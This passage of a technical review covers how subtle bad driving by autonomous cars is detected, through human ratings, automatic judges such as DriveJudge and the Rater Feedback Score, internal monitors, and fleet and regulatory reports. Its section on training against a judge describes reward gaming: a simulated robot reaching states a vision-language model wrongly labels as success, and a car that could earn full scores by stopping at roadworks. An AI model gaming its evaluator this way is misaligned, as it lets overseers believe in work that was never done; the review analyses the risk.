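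People rated drives that passed the check as safer than drives that failed it. But the check gives the same fail whether the car drifts onto empty grass or towards an obstacle, while adding obstacles made failed drives seem much less safe to people. Obstacles made no significant difference to how people rated drives that passed. The check also passes some plainly bad driving. Birchler and colleagues show one car driving over sharp speed bumps at 50 km/h and another running a red light, both while staying in lane.

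Some participants complained about subtler behaviour. One described "very slow driving, unsmooth behavior" and abrupt stops in front of obstacles, none of which a lane check measures.

The headset made no significant difference to how safe participants felt, but they felt safer when they could control the car's speed with a keyboard. This may be partly because they slowed the car down, which would make the drive itself safer. Even so, a developer who collects ratings from test drivers with a brake pedal should be careful about applying them to robotaxi passengers, who have none.

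The study has limits. Most participants came from academic computer science, and the question was about safety. Someone might rate a car that waits a minute at an empty junction as very safe, even if they would hate to ride in it.

### Scoring a car against rated paths

Waymo has published ratings that penalise needless caution. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) contains 4,021 short recordings of rare situations, such as debris on the road or a cyclist losing control. For each scored scene, trained raters chose three possible five-second paths and rated each one. A path starts with 10 points and loses 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for unnecessary braking or for inefficiency, which includes hesitation and overreacting to distant objects.

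A new driving system will rarely plan exactly one of these paths, so its score depends on how close it comes. If a path has a rating of $s$, the plan earns

$$s \times 0.1^{\max(e-1,\,0)},$$

where $e$ is the plan's distance from the rated path divided by the distance allowed. The formula uses whichever error is larger relative to its limit, along the road or across it. At higher speeds the plan may be 7.2 metres ahead or behind after five seconds, and 1.8 metres to either side.

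If a car brakes lightly for no reason and ends up 9 metres short of a path rated 10, then $e = 9/7.2 = 1.25$ and the plan scores $10 \times 0.1^{0.25} \approx 5.6$. The Rater Feedback Score uses the best result across the three rated paths, averages the results at three and five seconds, and has a minimum of 4.

This scoring method can give a needless stop a high or low score, depending on whether one of the three rated paths includes it. If one does, the standard deductions are 1 point for braking and 1 for inefficiency, so a car that stops earns 8. If none does, the same stop will usually earn the minimum of 4. An 8 is a good score, since *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) includes methods averaging 7.84 and 7.86 among the ten best published results.

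The score can miss hesitation at low speed. When the rated path starts at walking pace or from a standstill, the limits on deviation along the road shrink to 2 metres after three seconds and 3.6 metres after five. If the best path creeps forward by less than these limits, a car that doesn't move gets the same score.

Xu and colleagues support the score by showing that it rose from 7.14 to 7.39 as they gave a system more suitable training, more cameras and more computation. This evidence is reassuring but indirect. *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a more direct test called FluidTest, in which raters see a system's plan beside the path an expert driver took and decide whether the plan adds any threat.

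Of the plans with the highest Rater Feedback Scores, 40% still added a threat. In one scene, the expert gave way to a cyclist and the system's plan did not, but the plan still scored a perfect 10. The path that Waymo's raters had marked 10 didn't give way either, so the formula had worked correctly and the disagreement was between two groups of people.

### Where EPDMS and people disagree

If EPDMS, the composite score built from written rules, matches human judgement, it should give trained human drivers nearly full marks. *DriveCritic* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that the human drivers in its test recordings averaged only 0.90. They rarely broke the safety rules but lost points on lane keeping and progress.

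A car fails the lane-keeping rule if it stays more than half a metre from the lane centre for over two seconds. A driver who moves over to leave room for a stopped vehicle can easily fail it, and a driver who slows down because the road ahead looks uncertain loses progress points.

The score's filter for justified breaches closes less than half of the gap between human drivers and a perfect score. *DriveStack-VLA* (2026) reports that human drivers score 90.3 out of 100 without the filter and 94.5 with it. They lose about 4 of the remaining 5.5 points on progress, because the filter doesn't cover drivers who merely slow down.

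Song and colleagues then looked for scenes where the rules were likely to be misleading. They paired each human path with an alternative that scored differently on lane keeping or progress, and one of the authors picked the better path in each of the 1,166 test pairs:

| What the pair contrasts | Test pairs | Annotator preferred the human's path |
|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping and progress | 663 | 91.7% |
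| Progress only | 503 | 60.4% |

EPDMS gave the higher score to the preferred path in 41.4% of the pairs, which is worse than chance. This is partly because the researchers selected scenes where human drivers had scored badly. The result shows that EPDMS handles these scenes poorly, but not how common they are.

The researchers trained a vision-language model, also called DriveCritic, to choose between two paths. It receives camera images, a map showing both paths, the car's speed and acceleration, and the scores for progress and lane keeping. It writes out its reasoning, then names one path. Its choice matched the annotator's on 76.0% of the pairs, compared with 55.2% for GPT-5 and 53.3% for OpenAI's o3 without extra training.

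Always choosing the human's path would have done slightly better. The annotator preferred that path in 912 of the 1,166 pairs, so this rule would have been right 78% of the time. A tester can't use it on a new drive with no human path to choose. But because the annotator usually preferred the human's path, a model might do well on this test by recognising paths that look human, without detecting what makes them better.

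The model was also sensitive to the order of the two paths, and changed its choice in 18% of the pairs when the researchers swapped them.

GPT-5 did much better with detailed instructions, matching 82% of the labels when given a prompt distilled from the annotator's guideline for the progress-only pairs. This suggests that a written guideline can convey much of the annotator's judgement, at least for one narrow type of decision. It doesn't show that other people would agree with the guideline.

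### Letting a model choose the rules

Vision-language models can often recognise why a car is moving over, but they are poor at measuring how far it has moved. *DriveJudge* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a vision-language model to select, based on the scene, which of seven rules are useful for judging the drive. Ordinary code then measures how well the car followed those rules.

Let $s_m$ be the score for rule $m$, from 0 to 1, and $w_m$ its weight. The gate $g_m$ is 1 if the model says that the rule applies and 0 if not. The total is

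$$S = \prod_{m \in P} \big(g_m s_m + 1 - g_m\big) \times \frac{\sum_{m \in A} g_m w_m s_m}{\sum_{m \in A} g_m w_m}.$$

$P$ contains the rules on collisions, the drivable area and driving direction. $A$ contains the rules on progress, time to collision, lane keeping and comfort. When a gate is 0, a rule in $P$ contributes a factor of 1, and a rule in $A$ is left out of both sums.

In one of the recorded drives, a car crosses a double yellow line to get around a stopped truck, and the annotators found this reasonable. Suppose the car scores ½ for driving direction, 0 for lane keeping, 0.8 for progress and 1 for everything else. With weights of 5 for progress and time to collision and 2 for lane keeping and comfort, as in EPDMS, applying every rule gives

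$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times \frac{5(0.8) + 5(1) + 2(0) + 2(1)}{14} = \tfrac{1}{2} \times \frac{11}{14} \approx 0.39.$$

If the model sees the truck and drops driving direction and lane keeping, the score becomes

$$1 \times \frac{5(0.8) + 5(1) + 2(1)}{12} = \frac{11}{12} \approx 0.92.$$

Unlike the filter in EPDMS, DriveJudge doesn't need a human drive to compare against, so a tester could use it on scenes that no person has driven.

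But a single wrong gate can give a bad drive a perfect score. A car that stops between two cardboard boxes makes no progress and may score 1 on everything else. With every rule in force, its overall score is $9/14 \approx 0.64$. If the model switches off the progress rule because of the boxes, the score rises to 1. This mistake is plausible because the model's instructions include a warning that progress "may not make sense" when a sudden obstacle appears.

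DriveJudge also cannot detect a fault that none of its rules measures. If all seven rules score 1, the total is 1 whatever the model outputs. Annotators rejected a drive in which a car ran a red light, but none of the seven rules covers traffic lights.

### How DriveJudge learned which rules to drop

The training data came from a public collection of more than 300,000 driving recordings. Sun, Xie and colleagues selected segments where the human driver had scored badly on the rules, and asked annotators whether the driving was reasonable in context. This produced 10,732 labelled segments, which they cut into 33,577 two-second windows, and 15.3% of the windows count as failures.

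The annotators judged drives, not individual rules, so the researchers had to work out which rules should have applied. If the annotators approved a drive that scored below a rule's cut-off, the researchers marked that rule as one to drop. The cut-off was 0.7 for lane keeping, for example, and 0.5 for progress. If the annotators rejected the drive, every rule stayed in force.

These labels depend on both what was in the scene and whether the drive was good. A model could therefore score well by predicting whether the annotators would approve of the drive and dropping rules to match that prediction. Such a model would still be useful, but its list of dropped rules would be a poor explanation of its verdict.

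Even if a model predicted every label perfectly, the scores would match the annotators' verdicts on only 93.8% of the windows.

### Measuring how well a judge separates good from bad

The main measure in the DriveJudge study is the area under the curve (AUC). This is the chance that the judge gives a randomly chosen reasonable drive a higher score than a randomly chosen unreasonable one, with a tie counting as half. A judge that guesses gets 50%, and a perfect one gets 100%.

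For example, suppose three reasonable drives score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two unreasonable drives score 0.7 and 0.3. Pairing each reasonable drive with each unreasonable one gives six pairs. The reasonable drive scores higher in every pair except 0.4 and 0.7, so the AUC is $5/6 \approx 83\%$.

On 1,083 test windows, the results were:

| Judge | AUC (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, scoring the drive directly | 48.6 |
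| Gemini 3.1, scoring the drive directly | 56.6 |
| EPDMS | 57.7 |
| Small model trained to score the drive directly | 68.7 |
| DriveJudge, small model | 78.0 |
| DriveJudge, larger model | 78.9 |

Training on human labels helped a great deal, and using code to take the measurements added another nine points. Models newer than GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 are now available and may do better.

Accuracy can mislead here in a way that AUC does not, because 76.7% of the test windows were reasonable and a judge that approved every window would be 76.7% accurate. GPT-5.4 did about the same, judging about 77% of the windows correctly when the researchers counted any score above 0.8 as a pass. The larger DriveJudge model reached 83.5%.

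The comparison puts EPDMS at a disadvantage because the researchers chose recordings that scored low on its rules. The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary drives, where a low score more often means a real fault. However, 23% of the test windows were failures, and if failures were much rarer on ordinary drives, a larger share of DriveJudge's flags would be false alarms.

When Sun, Xie and colleagues scored eight planners with both DriveJudge and EPDMS, the two methods ranked them almost identically. DriveJudge gave every planner a higher score, but only the planners in third and fourth place, separated by 0.001, swapped positions. DriveJudge is therefore more useful for deciding whether a particular drive was bad than for choosing between these planners.

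### Labels from human driving

All of DriveJudge's approved and rejected drives came from human drivers. The annotators caught examples of people cutting corners and running red lights. But people very rarely stop indefinitely beside an empty lane or brake hard for debris that isn't there, so a judge trained on their drives gets few examples of the mistakes that make autonomous cars annoying.

A second test partly addresses this. On 862 of the DriveCritic pairs, DriveJudge chose the preferred path 82.8% of the time, compared with 76.3% for DriveCritic and 56.5% for EPDMS. One path in each pair came from a fixed library of possible paths instead of a human driver. The library paths aren't the plans of a real driving system either. A rule that picked the path closest to the human's chose the preferred path 70.5% of the time.

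In FluidTest, Sun, Zheng and colleagues tested real plans from three automated planners on 151 difficult scenes and found an added threat in 51% to 65% of the scenes, depending on the planner. The raters were told to flag any plausible future risk, so these figures don't mean that half of the plans were dangerous. The most common type of problem was low-quality driving, which appeared in 28% to 33% of the scenes.

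General models again did poorly on this task. A small version of ChatGPT 5.4 found only 8% of the threats in scenes where at least one researcher had seen an added threat in one planner's output, although it raised no false alarms. A much smaller open model, trained on the human labels, found all the threats in the test set, and three quarters of its flags were correct.

Another weakness is that these judges assess only a few seconds of driving. DriveJudge's model is given a two-second clip with the next four seconds of the car's path drawn on it, and the Rater Feedback Score covers five seconds. Like EPDMS, they can therefore detect hard braking or a wobble, but not a long wait or a detour.

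These judges all score a plan against recorded traffic, so they don't account for how other road users would react to it. If a car brakes for no reason, the vehicle behind still follows its recorded path. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* lists these missing reactions among the reasons such scores disagree with full simulations. DriveJudge has not yet been tested in a simulation where other traffic responds.

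### When the raters disagree

An automatic judge cannot match everyone if the people it learns from disagree. The raters in the 2021 study agreed only modestly about ten-second clips of a car on an empty road. In FluidTest, three researchers reached a high kappa of 0.71, but two people from outside the project were less consistent and found it hard to imagine the car's motion from a line drawn on a picture.

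Two of the three researchers also gave noisy answers at first, but they became more consistent with practice and after the team added examples to the instructions. The examples help raters notice details, such as a car drifting towards traffic cones, but they also show raters how much risk the team accepts. Higher agreement may therefore partly reflect more people applying one team's standard.

Researchers often deal with disagreement by removing the disputed cases. One annotator labelled the whole DriveCritic test set and threw out pairs that seemed too ambiguous. Sun, Xie and colleagues later removed another 304 of the 1,166 pairs because they saw no clear preference in them. In many of these, both paths were safe, and one crept forward while the other stayed still. Removing the 304 pairs raised EPDMS's agreement with the labels from 41.4% to 56.5%.

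The effect was even larger in FluidTest, where one trained model's accuracy rose from 72% to 100% when the researchers excluded cases on which the three raters had disagreed. The perfect score is weak evidence because the published percentages are consistent with a filtered test set of as few as 14 cases. Still, many of the model's apparent errors probably came from cases on which the raters had disagreed.

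Removing these cases makes a test cleaner, but it may also remove the ones most relevant to a tester interested in subtle behaviour. Passengers often disagree, for example, about whether a car should creep forward or wait. FluidTest handles some of these cases better by letting raters answer "not sure" and having a person make the final decision when its automatic checks cannot settle a case. This makes the judge a partial oracle.

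### Training a car to satisfy the judge

A judge that can score any drive is also a tempting source of rewards for reinforcement learning. Poutine, a planner built on a vision-language model, was trained with the Rater Feedback Score as its reward and then scored 7.99 on that measure, the highest of the methods that Xu and colleagues describe in detail. They conclude that reinforcement learning works well when the reward matches the final test. The result doesn't show how much of the gain a passenger would notice.

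Training a network on the judge's scores can steer it towards the judge's mistakes. Suppose a judge wrongly approves one bad manoeuvre in a hundred. On a random sample of drives this hardly matters. But a network that tries millions of manoeuvres and repeats those with the highest scores may settle on the bad manoeuvre that the judge approves, and the judge's error rate on that network's driving could then be close to 100%.

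*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes a simulated robot trained to assemble a nut, with a vision-language model's judgement of success as its only reward. The reward rose steadily during training, but the robot never completed the task. The model had often labelled the task complete too early, and the robot learned to reach the situations that triggered those labels.

A driving system trained on DriveJudge might find similar gaps. If DriveJudge's model drops the progress rule whenever cones are nearby, the car could get a full score by stopping at all roadworks. Measuring collisions and lane position in code makes some kinds of cheating harder, but the driving system could still exploit how the model chooses rules. Sun, Xie and colleagues leave training on their judge to future work.

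*DriveReward* (2026) argues that a reward model trained only on people's preferences is not enough for driving, because driving also has explicit measures that a judge should include. Adding these measures would help with faults that people already know how to measure, but not much with a needless stop that neither the preference data nor the measures cover.

Once a developer has used a judge to train a car, a high score from that judge is no longer independent evidence that the car drives well. New human ratings of the car's own driving would be a better test, and they need not take long to collect. FluidTest's raters took five to seven seconds per plan on average, so one trained person could check a thousand plans in about two hours.

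## Can signals from inside the system warn of bad driving?

Signals from inside the driving system may warn of bad driving without the human-labelled drives that a judge trained on human opinion needs. If the system's camera images look unlike the ones it learned from, or if its output is very uncertain, a tester has reason to suspect its driving even when no rule describes the fault. A program that checks for such signals, called a monitor, can run in the car to warn of trouble or in simulation to pick out drives for closer review.

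### Unfamiliar images

Stocco, Calzana and colleagues (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, presented SelfOracle, an early monitor for driving networks. It uses only the images from the front camera:

1. An autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it, trains on pictures of normal driving in sunny weather.
2. SelfOracle compares each rebuilt image with the original. The average squared difference between their pixels is the reconstruction error, which tends to be higher for scenes unlike the training images.
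3. It fits a gamma distribution, a lopsided bell curve for positive numbers, to the errors from normal driving.
4. The tester chooses an acceptable false-alarm rate $\epsilon$. SelfOracle then sets the threshold $\theta = F^{-1}(1 - \epsilon)$, where $F(x)$ is the share of normal errors that are no larger than $x$.
5. During a drive, it averages the last few errors and raises an alarm if the average is above $\theta$.

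In one example from the study, the fitted curve has a shape of 15 and a rate of 392, so the mean error is $15/392 \approx 0.038$. The thresholds are then:

| Accepted false-alarm rate | Threshold |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.056 |
| 1% | 0.065 |
| 0.1% | 0.076 |

Averaging matters because the simulator produced 10 to 12 images a second, so without it a 1% false alarm rate per image would mean a false alarm about every nine seconds. Suppose the tester accepts a 1% rate and averages the errors over three images. Errors of 0.04, 0.09 and 0.04 average 0.057, which is too low to set off the alarm despite the one odd image. Errors of 0.06, 0.07 and 0.08 average 0.07, which does set it off.

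### What SelfOracle anticipated

The researchers tested three lane-keeping networks on three tracks in eight conditions, including night, rain, snow and fog, which made 72 simulations. An alarm counted only if it came in a three-second window that ended more than four seconds before a crash or road departure. The best-known version of SelfOracle gave these results:

| Accepted false-alarm rate | Failures anticipated | False alarms, normal conditions | False alarms, altered conditions | Share of alarms that were right, altered conditions |
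|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 4.6% | 12% | 28% |
| 1% | 56% | 0.2% | 5% | 32% |

The paper's introduction gives a false-alarm rate of 1% alongside the 77%, but the rate in its results is 4.6% at that setting. In altered conditions, more than two thirds of the alarms were false at either setting.

SelfOracle could predict failures up to six seconds ahead almost as accurately as it could over shorter periods. Stocco and colleagues advise caution about this result because they made the weather worsen gradually. Heavy rain would have raised the reconstruction error well before the car left the road, so SelfOracle may have been detecting the rain more than the coming failure.

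A bigger limitation for detecting subtle behaviour is that SelfOracle's score doesn't depend on what the car does. Two cars with the same view of a clear road get the same score even if one of them is braking for no reason.

### When copies of a network disagree

Other monitors measure the driving network's uncertainty. Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, compared two ways to do this. A deep ensemble consists of several copies of a network, each trained from a different random starting point. Monte Carlo dropout runs one network on the same image several times, switching off a random selection of its units each time. Both methods measure uncertainty by the spread of the answers.

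Suppose five copies output steering angles of 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1 degrees for one image, and −6, 0, 2, 5 and 9 degrees for another. The average is 2 degrees for both images, so it gives no warning that the copies disagree more on the second. The standard deviation does show this, because it rises from 0.06 degrees to 5.

The researchers used the lane-keeping network DAVE-2 and 265 failures, in which the car left the track. Some came from bad weather or darkness, and others from networks with seeded faults driving in sunshine. They also tested ThirdEye, which tracks the parts of the image that most influence the network. The table gives the share of failures that each monitor anticipated, averaged over warnings one, two and three seconds ahead:

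| Monitor | Severe weather or darkness | Milder weather | Seeded faults in sunshine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfOracle | 95% | 84% | 57% |
| ThirdEye | 94% | 75% | 95% |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 32 samples | 96% | 83% | 95% |
| Ensemble of 10 networks | 100% | 92% | 95% |

The last column is the most relevant to subtle faults, because the road looks normal and the problem is in the network. SelfOracle did much worse there, anticipating only 41% of the failures three seconds ahead. The ensemble anticipated 95% on average and raised no false alarms in that group.

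However, the researchers chose each monitor's best threshold using these same results, so the monitors would probably perform somewhat worse on a new system. The car also drove at a constant 30 miles per hour, so the experiment could not include a needless stop.

### Reading the network's internal state

A more recent monitor looks for signs of trouble in the numbers that a driving network calculates on the way to its decision. Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *SRP*, tested this on three networks that keep a separate list of numbers for each nearby road user, each piece of the road map and the car itself. SRP turns each list into a risk score $\ell_i$, using weights that it learns, and combines the $N$ scores:

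$$g = \log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\ell_i}\right).$$

This formula stops the low scores of many harmless objects from masking the high score of one dangerous object. Suppose 19 objects score −4 and one scores 3. Their plain average is −3.65, which converts to a warning level of 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. The formula gives $g \approx 0.02$, which converts to 0.51.

SRP learns its weights from images recorded in the two seconds before a failure, so someone must first define failure. Here the definition covered collisions, running red lights or stop signs, and leaving the route. A simulation could also end because the car was blocked, but SRP did not learn to predict that.

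On the DriveTransformer network, SRP reached an AUC of 83%, compared with 72% for temporal consistency, a simpler measure of how much the car's recent plans and controls change. But when the researchers fixed the alarm thresholds in advance on separate routes, temporal consistency predicted 60% of failures and SRP predicted 44%, with similar false-alarm rates. SRP still did better on the other two networks.

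Temporal consistency may be more useful than SRP for finding subtle behaviour. A car whose plan keeps changing is hesitating, whether or not a crash follows, so a tester could use temporal consistency to check directly for hesitation.

### Searching near risky moments

Monitors can also help testers decide where to look for failures. Foresee, a tool by Naziri, Stocco and colleagues (2025), in *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, starts from simulated drives that passed and searches around their near misses. It needs no access to the network, because it works from the positions, speeds and turning rates that the simulator records:

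1. The forecaster finds other road users that came close to the tested car and checks whether their paths crossed its path. If they didn't, it varies the car's speed and turning rate slightly and checks whether any of the new paths comes within 2 metres of them. It then ranks the moments by risk.
2. The clipper cuts out three or five seconds on either side of each of the riskiest moments.
3. The mutator changes the nearest road user, for example by replacing a car with a faster model or altering its steering. It makes four variants of each clip and runs them.

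To test the forecaster, the researchers replaced it with SelfOracle or with random choice and left the other steps the same. These are the average numbers of collisions with ten-second clips and up to four risky moments per drive:

| How the tool chose moments | Interfuser | Transfuser |
|---|---|---|
| Foresee's forecaster | 93.7 | 28.3 |
| SelfOracle | 65.0 | 23.3 |
| Random choice | 32.7 | 20.7 |

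On Interfuser, an exhaustive search around every second of every drive found 233 collisions. Foresee found 40% as many in about a tenth of the time. The benefit was much less clear on Transfuser, another trained network that uses cameras and lidar. There, the difference between Foresee and random choice was very small relative to the variation in the results.

Some of these collisions may not have been the tested car's fault. Foresee picks the other vehicle's steering angle at random from the simulator's full range, so that vehicle could swerve into the tested car's path too late for any driver to react.

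Foresee also produced subtler behaviour in Apollo. When another vehicle edged into its lane, Apollo planned a sharp swerve and began to wobble. The wobble could grow until the car drifted out of its lane and hit a wall or pole. A passenger would object to the wobble even without a crash, but Foresee counts only collisions, so a drive in which the car wobbled and recovered would pass. Testers could detect the wobble by counting steering reversals in the same clips.

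### Confident mistakes and safe uncertainty

A suspicious signal and bad driving don't always occur together:

| | The car drives well | The car drives badly |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar scene and confident output | Correct silence | Missed failure: Apollo stops between two boxes |
| Strange scene or uncertain output | False alarm: the car drives safely through snow | Correct alarm: the car leaves the road in heavy rain |

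Apollo's stop would be especially hard for an uncertainty monitor to detect, because it comes from a fixed calculation that involves no uncertainty. Trained networks can have a similar problem, because copies that learned from the same recordings may share a bad habit and so agree. Copies may also disagree when nothing is wrong, for example if half would pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right.

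Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, measured this mismatch in networks that label pictures. One network labelled 93.7% of ordinary test images correctly, and 80.4% after the researchers brightened them. Given 1,000 images of each kind, a perfect detector of brightened images would flag all 1,000 brightened ones, including the 804 that the network would label correctly. It would also miss the network's 63 errors on ordinary images, about a quarter of the 259 errors in total.

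An experiment in the CARLA simulator shows how this can lead to wrong stops. In *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (2023), a car encountered pictures of stop signs on billboards and trucks carrying traffic lights, and stopped for them in places such as the middle of an intersection. The researchers considered these stops unsafe, but on a quiet street the same mistake would be needless caution. Three monitors tried to spot the misleading objects:

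| Monitor | Billboard stop signs spotted | Traffic lights on trucks spotted | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty of the object detector | 13% | 63% | 7% |
| Unfamiliar image features | 31% | 47% | 21% |
| Language model | 94% | 84% | 22% |

The first two monitors missed most of the billboards because the stop signs pictured on them were familiar objects, which the car recognised correctly. The car's mistake was to obey a pictured sign as if it were a real one. The language model did better because it received a description of the scene and was used to check whether anything in it might mislead the car.

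But the language model checked the scene twice a second, so a 22% false-alarm rate means one false alarm every two or three seconds. Many of these came from errors in the descriptions. With correct descriptions, the model spotted every misleading object and its false-alarm rate fell to 8%. The model dates from 2022, and current models would probably do better.

### Testing monitors on subtle behaviour

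Most of the evidence for these monitors comes from crashes, road departures and traffic violations. Stocco and colleagues also count jerky steering and excessive braking as misbehaviour, but leave predicting them to future work.

The closest existing experiment appears to be *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026). One of its tests used VAD, a trained planner, and counted a plan as a failure if it was more than 2 metres from a human driver's path, on average over three seconds. Several monitors tried to predict these failures:

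| Information the monitor used | AUC |
|---|---|
| VAD's internal planning state | 86.8% |
| The car's motion, its route command and VAD's planned path | 92.4% |
| All of the above | 91.7% |

The network's internal state contained some warning of bad driving, but information available outside the network provided a better one, and adding the internal state to that information brought no measurable improvement. In a version of the test that also counted collisions, the unfamiliarity of the camera images predicted bad driving no better than guessing, with an AUC of 50%.

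However, distance from a human's path is a poor measure of bad driving. After three seconds, 79% of VAD's plans were more than a metre ahead of or behind the human driver, and many of these differences would not bother a passenger. VAD also planned from recordings without driving the car, so the test could not include a long pointless wait.

A better experiment would use drives rated by people who had not seen the monitor's output. It would need good and bad driving in both familiar and unfamiliar scenes, because if all the bad drives took place in the rain, a rain detector would score very well. The drives would also have to be long enough to include waits and detours.

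The tester should set the alarm threshold before seeing the test drives, because SRP lost its lead on DriveTransformer when the threshold was set in advance. The monitor should also have to beat simple checks, such as a timer that runs while the car stands still. About 100 bad drives would be enough to estimate the share the monitor catches to within ten percentage points. The tester would need many more good drives, because when bad driving is rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct ones.

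Some of the material for such an experiment already exists. The 33 faulty versions of Chauffeur that Jahangirova and colleagues used never crashed or crossed a line. If people rated how these versions drive, testers could check whether a monitor's warnings match the ratings. To study needless stops, testers could rebuild the scenes in which PlanFuzz made Apollo and Autoware stop, then run trained driving networks in them.

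## How are such behaviours found on public roads?

Testers can simulate only the scenes they think of, so some faults first appear on public roads. The developer may find them in the cars' recordings or in requests for remote help. Riders, residents and emergency crews report others, and regulators collect some of these reports and can demand more data. Each source has its own false alarms and missed failures.

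### Triggers in the fleet's logs

The simplest way to search a fleet's recordings is with a trigger, a rule that picks out every moment when a measurement crosses a limit. A trigger can cover trips that nobody complained about, but it has the same weakness as any fixed limit on braking.

An investigation of Cruise by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, shows how many events may need review. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024), which closed the case, the data included 7,632 hard-braking events, selected by thresholds such as the rate of deceleration "without regard to the appropriateness of the braking". NHTSA concluded that Cruise's cars had contributed to ten crashes, or about one for every 760 events. The rest could have been anything from excellent emergency stops to pointless ones. Reviewing all 7,632 events at three minutes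 each would take one person about 380 hours.

Waymo has automated much of this review with an AI model called the Critic. Waymo says it detects "undesirable driving behaviors" in simulation and across the millions of miles that the fleet drives each week. The company has tuned it to catch breaches of safety and traffic law, and to assess how smoothly a car turns and how comfortably it brakes. Engineers can then concentrate on the most complex cases.

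The Critic has two versions. A large "teacher" analyses driving and produces training data for a smaller "student", which is efficient enough to run on hundreds of millions of miles of driving. The student picks out problematic scenes in the logs and gives feedback on driving quality.

The Critic comes close to a detector for subtle undesirable behaviour, but Waymo's descriptions of it don't include rates of false alarms or missed failures. Waymo says the Critic, the simulator and the driving system all share one underlying model. The company warns that without a discerning Critic, the driving system risks "grading its own homework", and sharing a model could leave some of that risk in place. For example, if the model doesn't recognise a coned-off lane, the car may drive into it and the Critic may not flag the mistake.

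Waymo also uses the Critic in reinforcement learning, so the driving system could learn to exploit the Critic's mistakes. The feedback Waymo collects from riders and residents is a useful safeguard because it doesn't come from the Critic.

### Calls for remote help

When a robotaxi cannot decide what to do, it can ask a remote employee for advice. Records of these requests should be a good way to find long stops, since they show when a car asked for help and how long it waited.

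However, the car requests remote assistance only if it detects a problem. It has no reason to do so when it takes a detour or drives into a closed lane without recognising the closure. After Waymos entered freeway construction zones in spring 2026, the company made more remote assistance available for that situation, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). This helps only after something has recognised that the car is in a construction zone.

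### Complaints from riders and residents

Riders experience the whole trip, so their reports can reveal detours and other faults that a few seconds of data would not. Riders can also describe how a failure unfolded. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the Waymos that entered a work zone near San Francisco, said the car "started freaking out" as it approached merging lanes. But many robotaxis drive empty between trips, and a pedestrian who finds a car annoying may not know where to complain.

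Complaints may never reach the regulator. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2022) reports that when the agency began investigating Cruise in December 2022, it had received no complaints about the cars' braking or stalling. One likely reason is that Cruise and its parent company owned all the cars, so there were no private owners to complain.

Owners of cars with Tesla's driver-assistance system complained to Tesla and NHTSA about sudden slowing at higher speeds with nothing ahead in the lane. NHTSA closed its investigation into the complaints, partly because of "a low demonstrated hazard to drivers", but added that closing it was not a finding that no defect existed. Complaints can therefore show that a behaviour occurs without leading to a recall, because the regulator is concerned with danger rather than annoyance.

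### Reports from emergency crews

*As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a 2026 CNN investigation that drew on government records, police reports, lawsuits, complaints to cities and social media videos. CNN found hundreds of incidents in which Waymos allegedly entered construction zones, failed to yield to pedestrians, drove into flooded streets or got in the way of emergency responders.

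City leaders in Austin told CNN that Waymos had obstructed emergency operations, including the response to a mass shooting in March. San Francisco officials said police often had to deal with stalled robotaxis. Waymo's remote staff had also asked for welfare checks on passengers who didn't get out, some of whom were drunk and asleep.

In July, NHTSA told robotaxi companies to stop blocking first responders and to make changes by the end of the month, according to WTAM's *NHTSA Sends Warning To Robotaxi Companies* (2026).

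Waymo told CNN that the incidents were a tiny fraction of its millions of rides and that it had more than halved the emergency calls it makes about passengers. In late 2025 the company reported more than 90% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers have. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives the company's more recent figure of 95% fewer serious crashes.

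Both accounts can be true, because crash statistics don't include delayed ambulances. Legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith told CNN that robotaxis were replacing one set of transport problems with another. Waymo's "tiny fraction" is a share of rides and includes only recorded incidents.

Emergency crews are reliable witnesses to a car that blocks their way, but they are unlikely to report one that hesitates for five seconds. Their reports therefore cover the most disruptive stops but few minor ones.

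### What companies have to report

The main federal reporting duty covers crashes. It comes from an NHTSA order of 2021, the Standing General Order, and it doesn't cover every collision. Other records can include driving that hurt nobody:

| Record | When it arises | Would it include a needless stop that nobody hit? |
|---|---|---|
| Federal crash report | A crash meets the order's criteria | No |
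| Federal recall report | A manufacturer gives notice of a safety defect | Only if such stops are part of the defect |
| Answer to an NHTSA information request | NHTSA is investigating | Yes, if NHTSA asks about such stops |
| Police citation in California | An officer finds a traffic violation | Only if the stop broke a traffic law |

Maxwell reports that California recently adopted rules allowing police to cite the operators of autonomous vehicles. Arizona legislators proposed that companies report near misses to regulators, but the bill failed.

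### Cruise's unexpected braking

NHTSA opened the Cruise case after three crash reports. In each, a Cruise car braked hard in response to another road user approaching quickly from behind, who then hit it. All three cars had a safety driver at the wheel. The investigation also covered cars that stopped and stayed where they were.

NHTSA collected documents, videos and braking data from Cruise and information from five other operators. It decided that Cruise's braking had contributed to ten crashes, four of which injured a vulnerable road user. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024) counts only eight collisions that may be related to the defect. NHTSA and Cruise may have used different criteria, but deciding whether braking contributed to a crash takes judgement even with logs and videos.

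Cruise gave three causes for the unexpected braking:

- The software wrongly predicted where a close follower was about to go.
- The follower was so close that the sensors measured it less precisely.
- The software reacted to a supposed risk ahead that had nothing to do with the follower.

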